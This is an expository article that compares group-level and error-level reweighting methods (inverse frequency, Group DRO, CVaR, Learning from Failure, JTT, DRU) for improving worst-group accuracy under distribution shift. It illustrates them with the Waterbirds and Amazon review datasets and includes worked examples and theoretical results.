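# Weighting whole groups or weighting misclassified examples to raise worst-group accuracy under distribution shift

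## Worst-group accuracy and the shifts that threaten it

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the part of its data where it performs worst. Researchers report it alongside average accuracy because the average can hide failures. A classifier may label 97% of images correctly and still get more than a quarter of one recognizable kind wrong. Similar gaps occur in medical imaging, toxic comment filters and software that predicts star ratings from customer reviews.

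A common remedy is to give some training examples more weight than others. Methods upweight either every example from a group with low accuracy or only the examples the classifier gets wrong. How well either approach works depends partly on how the deployment data differ from the training data.

### Classifiers, losses and averages

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$, such as a photograph or the text of a review, and returns a label $y$ from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". In most current systems the function is a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as $\theta$. Training means adjusting $\theta$ until the outputs fit a set of examples with known labels.

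The loss $\ell(x, y; \theta)$ measures how badly the classifier does on one example. The simplest version is the 0-1 loss, which equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that its average is the error rate. Because it changes in jumps, it gives no hint of which small adjustment would help. Training therefore relies on a smoother loss, usually cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training examples:

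$$\text{Average loss} = \frac{\ell(x_1, y_1; \theta) + \ell(x_2, y_2; \theta) + \cdots + \ell(x_n, y_n; \theta)}{n}$$

Ordinary training gives each example the same weight, $1/n$, so small groups have very little effect on the result compared with large ones. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) gives this as the reason ordinary training does well on average but poorly on minority groups.

Practitioners divide their data into three parts. They fit the network to the training set and use a held-out validation set to choose settings, such as how long to train or how large to make the weights. They use the test set only for the final estimate of accuracy. This separation matters because a large network can fit its training examples perfectly without learning anything that carries over to new ones.

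### Groups, and a dataset of birds

A group is a subset of the data that someone has defined in advance. It may be all the reviews by one user, or all the images with one combination of label and background. If group $g$ has $n_g$ examples, the accuracy of a classifier $f_\theta$ on it is the fraction it gets right:

$$\text{Acc}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i = g} \mathbf{1}[f_\theta(x_i) = y_i]$$

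Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy are two ways of boiling these numbers down to one:

$$\text{Average} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{Acc}_g \qquad\qquad \text{Worst-group} = \min_{g}\, \text{Acc}_g$$

The standard illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of an existing photograph collection and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, and the two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The table combines image counts from *ExMap* (2024) with the accuracies that Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues measured after ordinary training in *Just Train Twice* (2021).

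| Group | Training images | Share of training | Test images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 72.6% |

The background has a spurious correlation with the label, meaning one that holds in training but not at test time. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) and wrong on the other 240. The trained network did much better than that on the two mismatched groups, so it must have learned something about the birds themselves, but its error rate there was still many times its error rate elsewhere.

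Almost none of this shows in the average, which is 97.3% when the four test accuracies are weighted by the training shares. The 56 waterbirds on land count for so little that perfect accuracy on their group would raise the average by only about 0.3 points, and total failure would still leave it above 96%. In another run, Sagawa and colleagues also reported an average of 97.3% for ordinary training, but with a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports 97.3% and 62.6%. Across all three runs, worst-group accuracy varies by more than twelve points while the average stays the same. The network with the 60.0% had classified every training image correctly, in all four groups, so its weakness showed only on new images.

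*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, classes the Waterbirds dataset as having a spurious correlation between bird and background, an imbalance between attributes and an imbalance between labels, with waterbirds in only 23% of the training images. An improvement on the dataset may come from correcting any of these three problems. Researchers still rely on it; *SAGE* (2026) is a recent example.

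### What a weight does

Giving example $i$ a weight $w_i$ multiplies its loss before averaging:

$$J_w(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

A weight of 5 has the same effect on this sum as putting five copies of the example into the training set. Each small training step moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and an example's weight scales its contribution to that step. Only relative weights affect where the minimum lies, so raising the weight of some examples shifts it in the same way as lowering the weight of the rest.

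A common choice of weight is the inverse of a group's share of the training data. In Waterbirds, this gives each waterbird on land a weight of about 86 and each landbird on land about 1.4, so one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. All four groups then have equal total weight, and the objective is the same as in ordinary training on a dataset with equal numbers from each group. More generally, Sagawa and colleagues state that if the training data follow a distribution $P$, minimizing the weighted loss is equivalent to minimizing the ordinary loss on a distribution $Q$, where $Q(z)$ is proportional to $w(z)P(z)$ and $w(z)$ is the weight on data point $z$.

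Group weighting gives every example in a group the same weight, which depends on the group's size, loss or accuracy. In Waterbirds, it could raise the weight of all 56 waterbirds on land, including those the classifier already gets right.

Error weighting gives extra weight to examples that a model misclassifies or has a high loss on, without using group labels. Among waterbirds on land, it would upweight only those the model got wrong, and it would also upweight the model's mistakes in the three other groups.

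Hybrid weighting takes the size of the weight from the group's results but applies it only to that group's misclassified examples.

### The same groups in new proportions

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, describe training and test data as two mixtures of groups, which they call domains. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of examples inside group $g$, and $q_g$ the share of the data that the group makes up:

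$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_g q_g^{\text{train}} P_g \qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_g q_g^{\text{test}} P_g$$

In the mildest kind of shift, every test group also occurs in training and only the shares change. In the Waterbirds test set, for example, landbirds and waterbirds each appear equally often on water and on land. Researchers computed the 97.3% average above by weighting the four group accuracies by their shares of the training set. Weighted by their shares of the test set, the same accuracies average 85.9%, because the groups that are harder to classify make up more of the test set.

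Average accuracy under any mixture of the four groups is a weighted average of their four accuracies, so it cannot fall below worst-group accuracy, here 72.6%. It equals that minimum when every example comes from the worst group. This is a good argument for targeting worst-group accuracy when nobody knows what group proportions to expect.

The floor holds only while each $P_g$ stays the same. That assumption is weakest for small groups, because a few dozen examples may represent their group badly. Jo and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which the task is to recognize blond hair and the smallest group is blond men. They changed this group's $P_g$ between training and test by keeping only men without glasses in its training images and only men with glasses in its test images. Group DRO, a method that concentrates training on the group with the highest loss,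 had a worst-group accuracy of 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original split.

### New groups made of familiar signals

A group can also be unseen, meaning it has no training examples. How hard an unseen group is depends on what its examples contain. A signal is any input feature that carries information about the label. The signals in an unseen group may all appear in the training examples of other groups.

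Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, take Waterbirds and leave waterbirds on land out of the training set altogether. The network still sees waterbirds (on water) and still sees land (behind landbirds), but it never sees the two together until the test. If a list of four zeros and ones encodes each group, with two places for the bird and two for the background, simple arithmetic recovers the missing group from the other three:

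$$\text{(waterbird, land)} = \text{(landbird, land)} - \text{(landbird, water)} + \text{(waterbird, water)}$$

Mahajan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a classifier that has learned the seen groups exactly can extend to any unseen group that can be written as a weighted sum of seen groups, with coefficients that add up to one. They also prove that it cannot in general extend to other unseen groups. They mainly assume that each attribute contributes separately to the log probability of an image, and that images with a given combination of attributes look the same in training and at test time. Real photographs will satisfy these assumptions only roughly.

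Experimental evidence suggests that a combination missing from training need not greatly reduce worst-group accuracy. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% on the usual Waterbirds and 83.0% on a version whose training set lacks some of the test groups. However, its method does not use weighting, and the result shows only that the training images contain enough information for the task.

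### New groups with signals absent from training

The hardest case is an unseen group whose examples carry a signal that no training group had. Yang and colleagues define a closely related shift, attribute generalization, in which an attribute has probability zero in training and a positive probability at test time. They describe it as harder than the other shifts they study and more common in real data.

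Deployed systems encounter unseen groups because they keep getting new users. Consider a classifier that reads a product review and predicts its rating from one to five stars, with each user's reviews as a group. In the WILDS version of the Amazon review data, the training set has 245,502 reviews from 1,252 users, and the test set has 100,050 reviews from 1,334 other users. Users differ in how they turn an opinion into stars. One reviewer quoted by Koh and colleagues complained that the color of a pair of shoes faded very quickly, but gave them five stars. A stricter customer might write the same sentence and give two. If some training users were equally strict and their reviews show it in a recognizable way, the new customer is an unseen group with familiar signals. If the customer's strictness shows only in slang or sarcasm that no training user wrote, the signal is new.

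Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, measured how much accuracy an ordinarily trained model loses on new users. On held-out reviews by users from the training set, average accuracy was 74.7% and accuracy on the worst user was 24.0%. On new users, the average was 71.9% and the worst user's accuracy was 12.0%. The drop in worst-user accuracy calls for some caution. Each user has 75 test reviews, so it is a fall from 18 correct answers to 9. There were also 1,334 new users, compared with 626 from the training set, and a larger pool tends to contain a worse extreme even if nothing else changes. Accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile, which is less sensitive to one odd reviewer, fell from 57.3% to 53.3%.

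We can't tell from these results how much of the loss comes from absent signals, because nobody has a list of the signals in real reviews. But *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) gave a classifier 20 other reviews by the same person along with the one to rate, and this improved both average and 10th-percentile accuracy on unseen reviewers. The links between writing style and rating habits among training users must hold at least partly for new users.

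Neither group weighting nor error weighting can teach a classifier what a signal means if that signal is absent from the training set. A weight multiplies the loss of a training example, so it cannot add examples that the set lacks; in the terms used above, $Q$ is zero wherever $P$ is zero. Weighting can still change how heavily the classifier relies on signals that old and new groups share, rather than on those found only in the training groups. On new groups with unfamiliar signals, any advantage of one rule over the other must come from this change.

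## How each rule assigns its weights

The rules below set an example's weight $w_i$ based on the size of its group, the model's results for the whole group, or the model's result on that example alone. Some rules fix the weights before training, while others update them as the model changes.

### Weights from group sizes

The inverse-frequency weights described earlier need only a count of each group. For an example in a group of size $n_{g_i}$, the weight is

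$$w_i = \frac{n}{n_{g_i}}$$

Practitioners often get the same effect by sampling. Sagawa and colleagues drew training examples from each group with equal probability instead of weighting the losses, because an earlier comparison had found this more effective than similar alternatives.

Subsampling reaches the same balance by discarding data until every group is as small as the smallest. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, discarded the data once, at random, before training. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA, where the smallest group has 1,387 images. Reweighting instead trains the network repeatedly on the same 56 waterbirds on land alongside thousands of other images. Idrissi and colleagues found that it needed more careful early stopping than subsampling.

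A rule without group labels can still balance the classes. In Waterbirds, this gives each waterbird a weight of 4.3 and each landbird 1.3. The imbalance within each class remains, so waterbirds on water outweigh waterbirds on land by 19 to 1 in total.

Inverse-frequency weights depend only on group size, so they stay the same whichever examples the model misclassifies. Size is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a small group may be easy to classify and a large one hard.

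### Group DRO: weights from group losses

The objective of Group DRO is to make the highest group loss as low as possible:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

where $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss over the training examples in group $g$.

Sagawa and colleagues rewrite the maximum as a choice of group weights $q_1,\dots,q_m$ that are at least zero and add up to 1. The least favorable choice puts everything on the group with the highest loss. Their algorithm moves toward that choice gradually, while the network is training:

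1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw one of its training examples.
2. Raise the group's weight according to the loss on that example: $q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta\,\ell(x,y;\theta)}$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a training step on the example, scaled by $q_g$.

In practice, Group DRO uses small batches instead of single examples. The algorithm samples every group equally often, so an example's effective weight is proportional to $q_g/n_g$, where $q_g$ is its group's weight and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in that group. If the $q_g$ start out equal, Group DRO begins as inverse-frequency weighting and moves away from it as the groups' losses diverge.

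The step size $\eta$ controls how fast weight shifts toward groups with higher loss. Suppose one group has a loss of 1.0, another has a loss of 0.2, and $\eta$ is 0.01. Each round of updates multiplies the ratio of their weights by $e^{0.008}$, or about 1.008. If the weights start equal, the ratio is 2.2 after 100 rounds and almost 3,000 after 1,000 rounds. In practice the first group's loss usually falls as its weight rises, which slows the growth.

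An earlier algorithm for Group DRO picked the group with the highest average loss at every iteration. Sagawa and colleagues replaced this with the gradual update because they had seen instability in some settings. Their version's training time differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%.

Group DRO can also correct for small groups, which tend to do worse on new data than their training loss suggests. The correction adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is tuned. At $C = 2$, the value that worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land.

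The exponential update causes trouble when a group's loss is high for reasons that training cannot remove. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, ran into this with speech recognition in several languages. Their loss tends to grow with the length of a recording, and many of the Spanish recordings were long. Group DRO gave Spanish a larger weight even though it was among the languages that the model recognized best. In such a case one group can end up drawing all the weight away from the others. Bartelds and colleagues' remedy divides the loss in the exponent by the group's current weight plus a constant $\alpha$:

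$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\eta\, L_g}{q_g+\alpha}\right), \quad\text{then rescale}$$

Here $L_g$ is the group's loss. A group that already has a large weight now gains weight more slowly. If three groups had constant losses of 3, 2 and 1, ordinary Group DRO would eventually put all the weight on the first. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the new rule's weights settle at 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12.

*STaR-DRO* (2026) limits the weights by smoothing the group losses over time and giving extra emphasis only to groups whose weight is above the uniform level. All other groups keep their normal weight, so emphasizing a hard group doesn't directly take weight from them.

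### Weights from individual errors

The idea of concentrating on mistakes is much older than these methods. AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduced in 1995, trains a series of simple classifiers and changes the weights after each one. As Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, describe it, all examples start with equal weight. If the classifier in round $t$ has a weighted error rate of $\varepsilon_t$, the algorithm computes

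$$a_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon_t}{\varepsilon_t}$$

and multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by $e^{a_t}$ and that of each correct one by $e^{-a_t}$. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With an error rate of 20%, errors double in weight and correct examples lose half of theirs. After rescaling, the errors hold exactly half the total weight. The final prediction is a weighted vote of all the classifiers. Freund and Schapire already warned that boosting seemed especially susceptible to noise, and a wrong label does look to the algorithm like a hard example.

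The methods below don't take a vote. They use errors or losses to train one final network.

**CVaR.** Conditional value at risk is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define it through weights $q_i$ with an upper limit:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\max_{q}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)\quad\text{where}\quad 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n},\ \ \sum_{i} q_i=1$$

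Without the limit, the maximum would put all the weight on one example. With it, the weight spreads evenly over the $\alpha n$ hardest examples and the rest get none. An equivalent formula uses a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\min_{\tau}\left\{\tau+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)-\tau,\,0\big)\right\}$$

Only examples with a loss above the threshold affect the training step. If ordinary training gives every example a weight of 1, this rule gives those examples a weight of $1/\alpha$ and the rest a weight of 0. For Waterbirds, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.2$, which gives 959 images a weight of 5 and the other 3,836 a weight of 0.

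Sorting the whole training set at every step would be slow, so Levy and colleagues apply the rule inside each small batch. In a batch of ten with $\alpha = 0.2$, only the two examples with the highest loss receive any weight. This underestimates the true CVaR on average, since a batch may contain few of the hardest examples, but in their experiments the difference was negligible even for batches of ten. The selection changes constantly, because an example drops out as soon as others have a higher loss and may come back later. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues tracked the selection on Waterbirds, the share of selected examples that were waterbirds on land fluctuated between 1% and 10%.

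**Learning from Failure.** Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks side by side. They push one of them, the biased model, toward whatever is easiest to learn, and use its failures to weight the examples for the other. The biased model has its own loss function. If $p$ is the probability that it gives to the correct label, the loss is

$$\frac{1-p^{\,k}}{k},\qquad 0<k\le 1$$

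Compared with cross-entropy, this multiplies each example's effect on the training step by $p^{\,k}$. With $k = 0.5$, an example at $p = 0.81$ keeps 90% of its effect and one at $p = 0.04$ keeps only 20%. The biased model therefore gets better at what it already does well and largely gives up on the rest. The weight for the other network, the debiased model, compares the two models' cross-entropy losses on the same example:

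$$w_i=\frac{\ell_{\text{biased}}(x_i,y_i)}{\ell_{\text{biased}}(x_i,y_i)+\ell_{\text{debiased}}(x_i,y_i)}$$

If the biased model gives the correct label for a waterbird on land a probability of 5% and the debiased model gives it 50%, the losses are 3.00 and 0.69, and the weight is 0.81. For a waterbird on water, with probabilities of 99% and 70%, the weight is 0.03. The weights change at every step because both models change. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) classes the method as "be different" supervision, in which a model learns to differ from one that is biased on purpose.

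This approach depends on the misleading feature being easier to learn than the right one. Nam and colleagues tested that assumption with colored handwritten digits, where color and digit matched in nearly all training images. A network trained to name the digit was 50.3% accurate on images without the match, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on data without it. The match did no harm when the task was to name the color, and accuracy was 99.97%. If the misleading feature were harder to learn, the examples the biased model misclassified would be the wrong ones to upweight.

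**Just Train Twice.** JTT does without the special loss and the paired training. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues first train an ordinary network, the identification model $f_{\text{id}}$, for $T$ epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training data. They then collect its mistakes in an error set:

$$E=\{(x_i,y_i):\ f_{\text{id}}(x_i)\neq y_i\}$$

A new network then trains with those examples multiplied by an upweight factor $\lambda$:

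$$J_{\text{JTT}}(\theta)=\lambda\,S_E(\theta)+S_{\text{rest}}(\theta)$$

where $S_E$ is the total loss on the error set and $S_{\text{rest}}$ is the total loss on all other training examples.

In practice, JTT puts $\lambda$ copies of each misclassified example and one copy of every other example into the training set. With $\lambda = 1$, this is ordinary training.

The length of the first stage, $T$, must be chosen carefully because a large network can eventually fit every training example, which leaves the error set empty. If the first stage is too short, the errors include many examples that the network hasn't had time to learn. On Waterbirds, values between 40 and 60 epochs worked well. The percentages that Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues report imply an error set of about 260 images there, including 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. More than half of the set consisted of waterbirds on water,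 whose background matches their label. With an upweight factor of 20, these 260 images would count as much as 5,200, more than the other 4,535 combined.

JTT's error set stays fixed throughout the second stage, whereas CVaR's selection changes during training. This difference appears to affect worst-group accuracy, which on Waterbirds was 77.1% when Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues recomputed JTT's set every 10 epochs and 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50.

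**Graded weights.** An error set gives near misses and confident mistakes the same weight. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) describes Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), which instead bases each example's weight on the first model's probability for the correct label, $\hat p_i$. The weight is proportional to $\beta_{y_i} e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$, where $\beta_{y_i}$ balances the classes and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as $\hat p_i$ rises. At $\gamma = 4$, an example with $\hat p_i = 0.05$ gets about 37 times the weight of one in the same class with $\hat p_i = 0.95$. AFR applies these weights to held-out data and retrains only the last layer.

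Weights for individual examples can also end up favoring small groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) scores each example within its class and gives larger weights to examples with lower scores. On a scale where uniform weighting is 1, the two small groups in Waterbirds had mean weights of 6.32 and 10.19, but the weights varied a good deal within each group. Inverse-frequency weighting would give every landbird on water a weight of 6.5 and every waterbird on land a weight of 21.4 on the same scale.

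### Weights from group ranks

*Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces Discounted Rank Upweighting (DRU). Its formula comes from a standard quality score for search results, which gives less credit to results further down the page. DRU ranks groups from worst to best, so the worst group gets the most weight.

The first epoch is ordinary training. After every epoch, the method sorts the groups by training accuracy and gives the worst one rank 0, the next one rank 1, and so on. A group with rank $r$ then has the following weight in the next epoch:

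$$w_g=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\log_2(C+2)}{\log_2(r+2)} & \text{if } r\le C\\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } r>C\end{cases}$$

With the cutoff $C$ at 10, the worst group gets a weight of 3.58, the next 2.26 and the third 1.79. The weight falls to 1.28 at rank 5 and 1 at rank 10. The cutoff also sets the maximum weight, $\log_2(C+2)$, so raising $C$ from 10 to 100 includes more groups and increases the worst group's weight from 3.58 to 6.67.

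The weights depend only on the order of the groups. The worst group gets a weight of 3.58 whether it trails the next by one point or by forty, and a group's weight cannot build up over time from high loss, as it can in Group DRO. But two groups with nearly equal accuracy can have quite different weights if both are near the bottom.

With many groups, how "rank" is defined makes a large difference. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried two definitions. In gDRU, $r$ is the group's position in the list, so with 1,252 Amazon reviewers and a cutoff of 10, only the ten reviewers the model does worst on get extra weight. In qDRU, $r$ is the group's percentile, so the same cutoff covers roughly the worst 125.

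Neither version corrects for group size. In Waterbirds, even the maximum weight at $C = 100$ would make the 56 waterbirds on land count as much as 374 images, far fewer than the 3,498 landbirds on land. The rule suits data with many groups of similar size better than data with a few groups of very different sizes.

DRU can apply its weights in two ways. The whole-group version, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues mark "+G", multiplies the loss on every example:

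$$J_{+G}(\theta)=\sum_{g}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in g} w_g\,\ell(x,y;\theta)$$

The version for misclassified examples, "+M", applies the weight only to those that the model got wrong in the previous epoch. If $E$ is the set of those errors,

$$J_{+M}(\theta)=\sum_{g}\left[\ \sum_{(x,y)\in g\cap E} w_g\,\ell(x,y;\theta)+\sum_{(x,y)\in g\setminus E}\ell(x,y;\theta)\right]$$

+M is a hybrid of group weighting and error weighting. It upweights only misclassified examples, but the size of the weight depends on the group's rank, so two identical mistakes get different weights if one is in the worst group and the other in the best. Ranking the groups requires knowing which examples belong to each, so +M needs group labels for the training data, just as +G does. Comparing +M with +G therefore shows the effect of narrowing a group weight to the errors, but not how a method without group labels would perform.

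Liu, Zhang and colleagues included simpler rules that help separate these effects. "Const" ignores the groups and multiplies the loss on all errors from the previous epoch by the same factor. It differs from JTT mainly in renewing the error set after every epoch. "Worst" applies a constant factor to the lowest-ranked group only, again in a +G and a +M version. They describe "Worst" as DRU with a cutoff of 0, but the DRU formula would then give the worst group a weight of 1, so the factor must be set separately.

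DRU is also related to objectives in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) that average the $k$ highest group losses or weight the group losses by rank.

### A worked example with three reviewers

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have each written ten reviews, and each reviewer is a group. After one epoch, a model gets six of Ana's reviews wrong, three of Ben's and one of Cleo's. Ana's group has rank 0, Ben's rank 1 and Cleo's rank 2.

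In this example, JTT uses an upweight factor of 2, and its error set is these ten mistakes. DRU uses a cutoff of 2, which makes its largest weight 2 as well. The weights for the three ranks are then $\log_2 4/\log_2 2 = 2$, $\log_2 4/\log_2 3 = 1.26$ and $\log_2 4/\log_2 4 = 1$. Inverse frequency gives all thirty reviews the same weight, $30/10 = 3$, which the table shows as 1 for easier comparison.

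| Reviews | Number | Inverse frequency | JTT | DRU, whole group (+G) | DRU, errors only (+M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, wrong | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ana, right | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben, wrong | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Ben, right | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.26 | 1 |
| Cleo, wrong | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cleo, right | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Ana's share of total weight** | | 33% | 40% | 47% | 43% |
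| **Errors' share of total weight** | | 33% | 50% | 39% | 46% |

Inverse-frequency weighting gives every review the same weight, because the groups are the same size. If Cleo had written only five reviews, the rule would have given each of them twice the weight of anyone else's, even if the model still did best on hers.

JTT and both versions of DRU double the weight of Ana's six errors, including any caused by a wrong label. Only +G gives extra weight to her four correct reviews. That may help if the model got them right by luck or for a bad reason, but not if it has already learned what it can from them. Only JTT gives extra weight to Cleo's one error. It doubles the weight whether the error reflects a pattern the model has missed or Cleo clicked on the wrong star.

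JTT still gives Ana's examples extra weight, without using author labels, because she has the most misclassified examples. Her share of the total weight rises from 33% to 40%, close to the 43% under +M. Error weighting becomes more like group weighting as the errors concentrate in fewer groups.

The rules also differ in whether the weights change during training. Suppose that after the next epoch the model gets only two of Ana's reviews wrong, but still gets three of Ben's and one of Cleo's wrong. Ben now has rank 0, so under +G the weight of each of his reviews rises from 1.26 to 2, while the weight of each of Ana's falls to 1.26. JTT keeps the original ten errors at 2 until the end of training, including those that the new model now classifies correctly.

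CVaR and Group DRO use losses to set their weights, so error counts alone are not enough to work them out. With $\alpha = 0.2$, CVaR would give a weight of 5 to the six reviews with the highest loss, regardless of who wrote them, and 0 to the other 24.

### What each rule requires

| Rule | Type | Group labels in training data | Extra training | Added settings | When weights change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
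| Inverse frequency, subsampling | Group | Yes | None | None | Never |
| Group DRO | Group | Yes | None | Step size $\eta$; optional $C$ for small groups | Every step |
| CVaR | Error | No | None | Fraction $\alpha$ | Every step |
| Learning from Failure | Error | No | A second network, trained alongside | Exponent $k$ | Every step |
| JTT | Error | No | A first run of $T$ epochs | $T$ and $\lambda$ | Once, after the first run |
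| DRU, whole group (+G) | Group | Yes | None, but needs group accuracies after each epoch | Cutoff $C$ | Every epoch |
| DRU, errors only (+M) | Hybrid | Yes | None, but needs group accuracies after each epoch | Cutoff $C$ | Every epoch |

The table has no column for group labels in the validation set because every entry would be "yes". Idrissi and colleagues point out that all the methods they compared, including ordinary training, need these labels to choose settings by worst-group accuracy. JTT and the other error rules therefore avoid group labels only during training. This still saves a lot of labeling because the validation set is usually much smaller than the training set.

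Extra training increases running time. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, an epoch took 39 minutes on average for both ordinary training and Group DRO, 74 minutes for JTT and 5 minutes for subsampling by group. Tuning more settings also takes longer, since each combination needs its own run. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried nine combinations of $T$ and $\lambda$ for JTT and four cutoffs for DRU.

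Group labels take more work to get for some datasets than for others. To label online comments by the demographic groups they mention, someone has to read every comment. Product reviews come with a user ID, so when each reviewer is a group, the reviews are already labeled and error weighting loses its main practical advantage.

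## What theory says about the two rules

Several weighting rules solve a worst-case problem. They look for the classifier with the lowest average loss after an imagined opponent, called the adversary, has put the weight where it hurts most. Carmon and Hausler (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration*, write group weighting and error weighting in the same form:

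$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q\in U}\ \sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

The rules differ in $U$, the set of weightings the adversary may choose from. In Group DRO, the adversary can only shift weight between whole groups, while in CVaR and similar rules it can weight each example separately, within a limit on how uneven the weights become.

### When the adversary can weight single examples

A freer adversary ought to mean better protection. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that in classification it gives almost none. Their adversary solves

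$$\max_{r}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,\ell_i\quad\text{where}\quad r_i\ge 0,\ \ \frac1n\sum_i r_i=1,\ \ \frac1n\sum_i f(r_i)\le\delta$$

Here $r_i$ is the weight on example $i$, $f$ is a convex function that measures how far the weights stray from 1, and $\delta$ is the limit on that deviation.

Under the 0-1 loss, the adversary moves weight from the correctly classified examples to the misclassified ones, and the resulting worst-case loss depends only on the number of errors. Of two classifiers, the one with fewer errors always has a lower worst-case loss, unless both have already reached the maximum of 1. Minimizing the worst-case loss therefore picks the same classifier as minimizing the average loss.

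For CVaR, the proof takes one line, which Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, supply. If a classifier makes $k$ errors on $n$ examples and no example can have a weight above $1/(\alpha n)$, the errors can hold at most $k/(\alpha n)$ of the total weight, and never more than all of it:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{error rate}}{\alpha}\right)$$

The formula contains no groups. Take the three reviewers from the earlier example, with ten reviews each, and three possible classifiers:

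| Classifier | Ana's errors | Ben's errors | Cleo's errors | Total | CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$ | Error rate on worst reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 0.67 | 60% |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 0.67 | 40% |
| C | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.60 | 90% |

CVaR gives A and B the same score and ranks C first, although C fails on nearly all of Ana's reviews. At $\alpha=0.2$, all three would score 1.

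This matters when the classifier with the fewest errors on the training distribution relies on a spurious correlation. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on such a correlation and its loss on new data from the training distribution, so using the correlation can improve performance as long as the distribution stays the same.

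Since training uses smooth losses instead of the 0-1 loss, Hu and colleagues analyzed those too. The adversary's best weight for an example depends only on the example's loss and never falls as the loss rises, so it is some function $h$ of the loss. Multiplying an example's effect on training by $h(\ell)$ is the same as switching to another loss, which they call steeper:

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{steep}}(\hat y,y)}{\partial \hat y}=h\big(\ell(\hat y,y)\big)\,\frac{\partial \ell(\hat y,y)}{\partial \hat y}$$

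where $\hat y$ is the model's output score. They proved that any point where worst-case training can settle is also a point where ordinary training with some steeper loss can settle. This holds for any binary classifier trained by following gradients, including deep networks.

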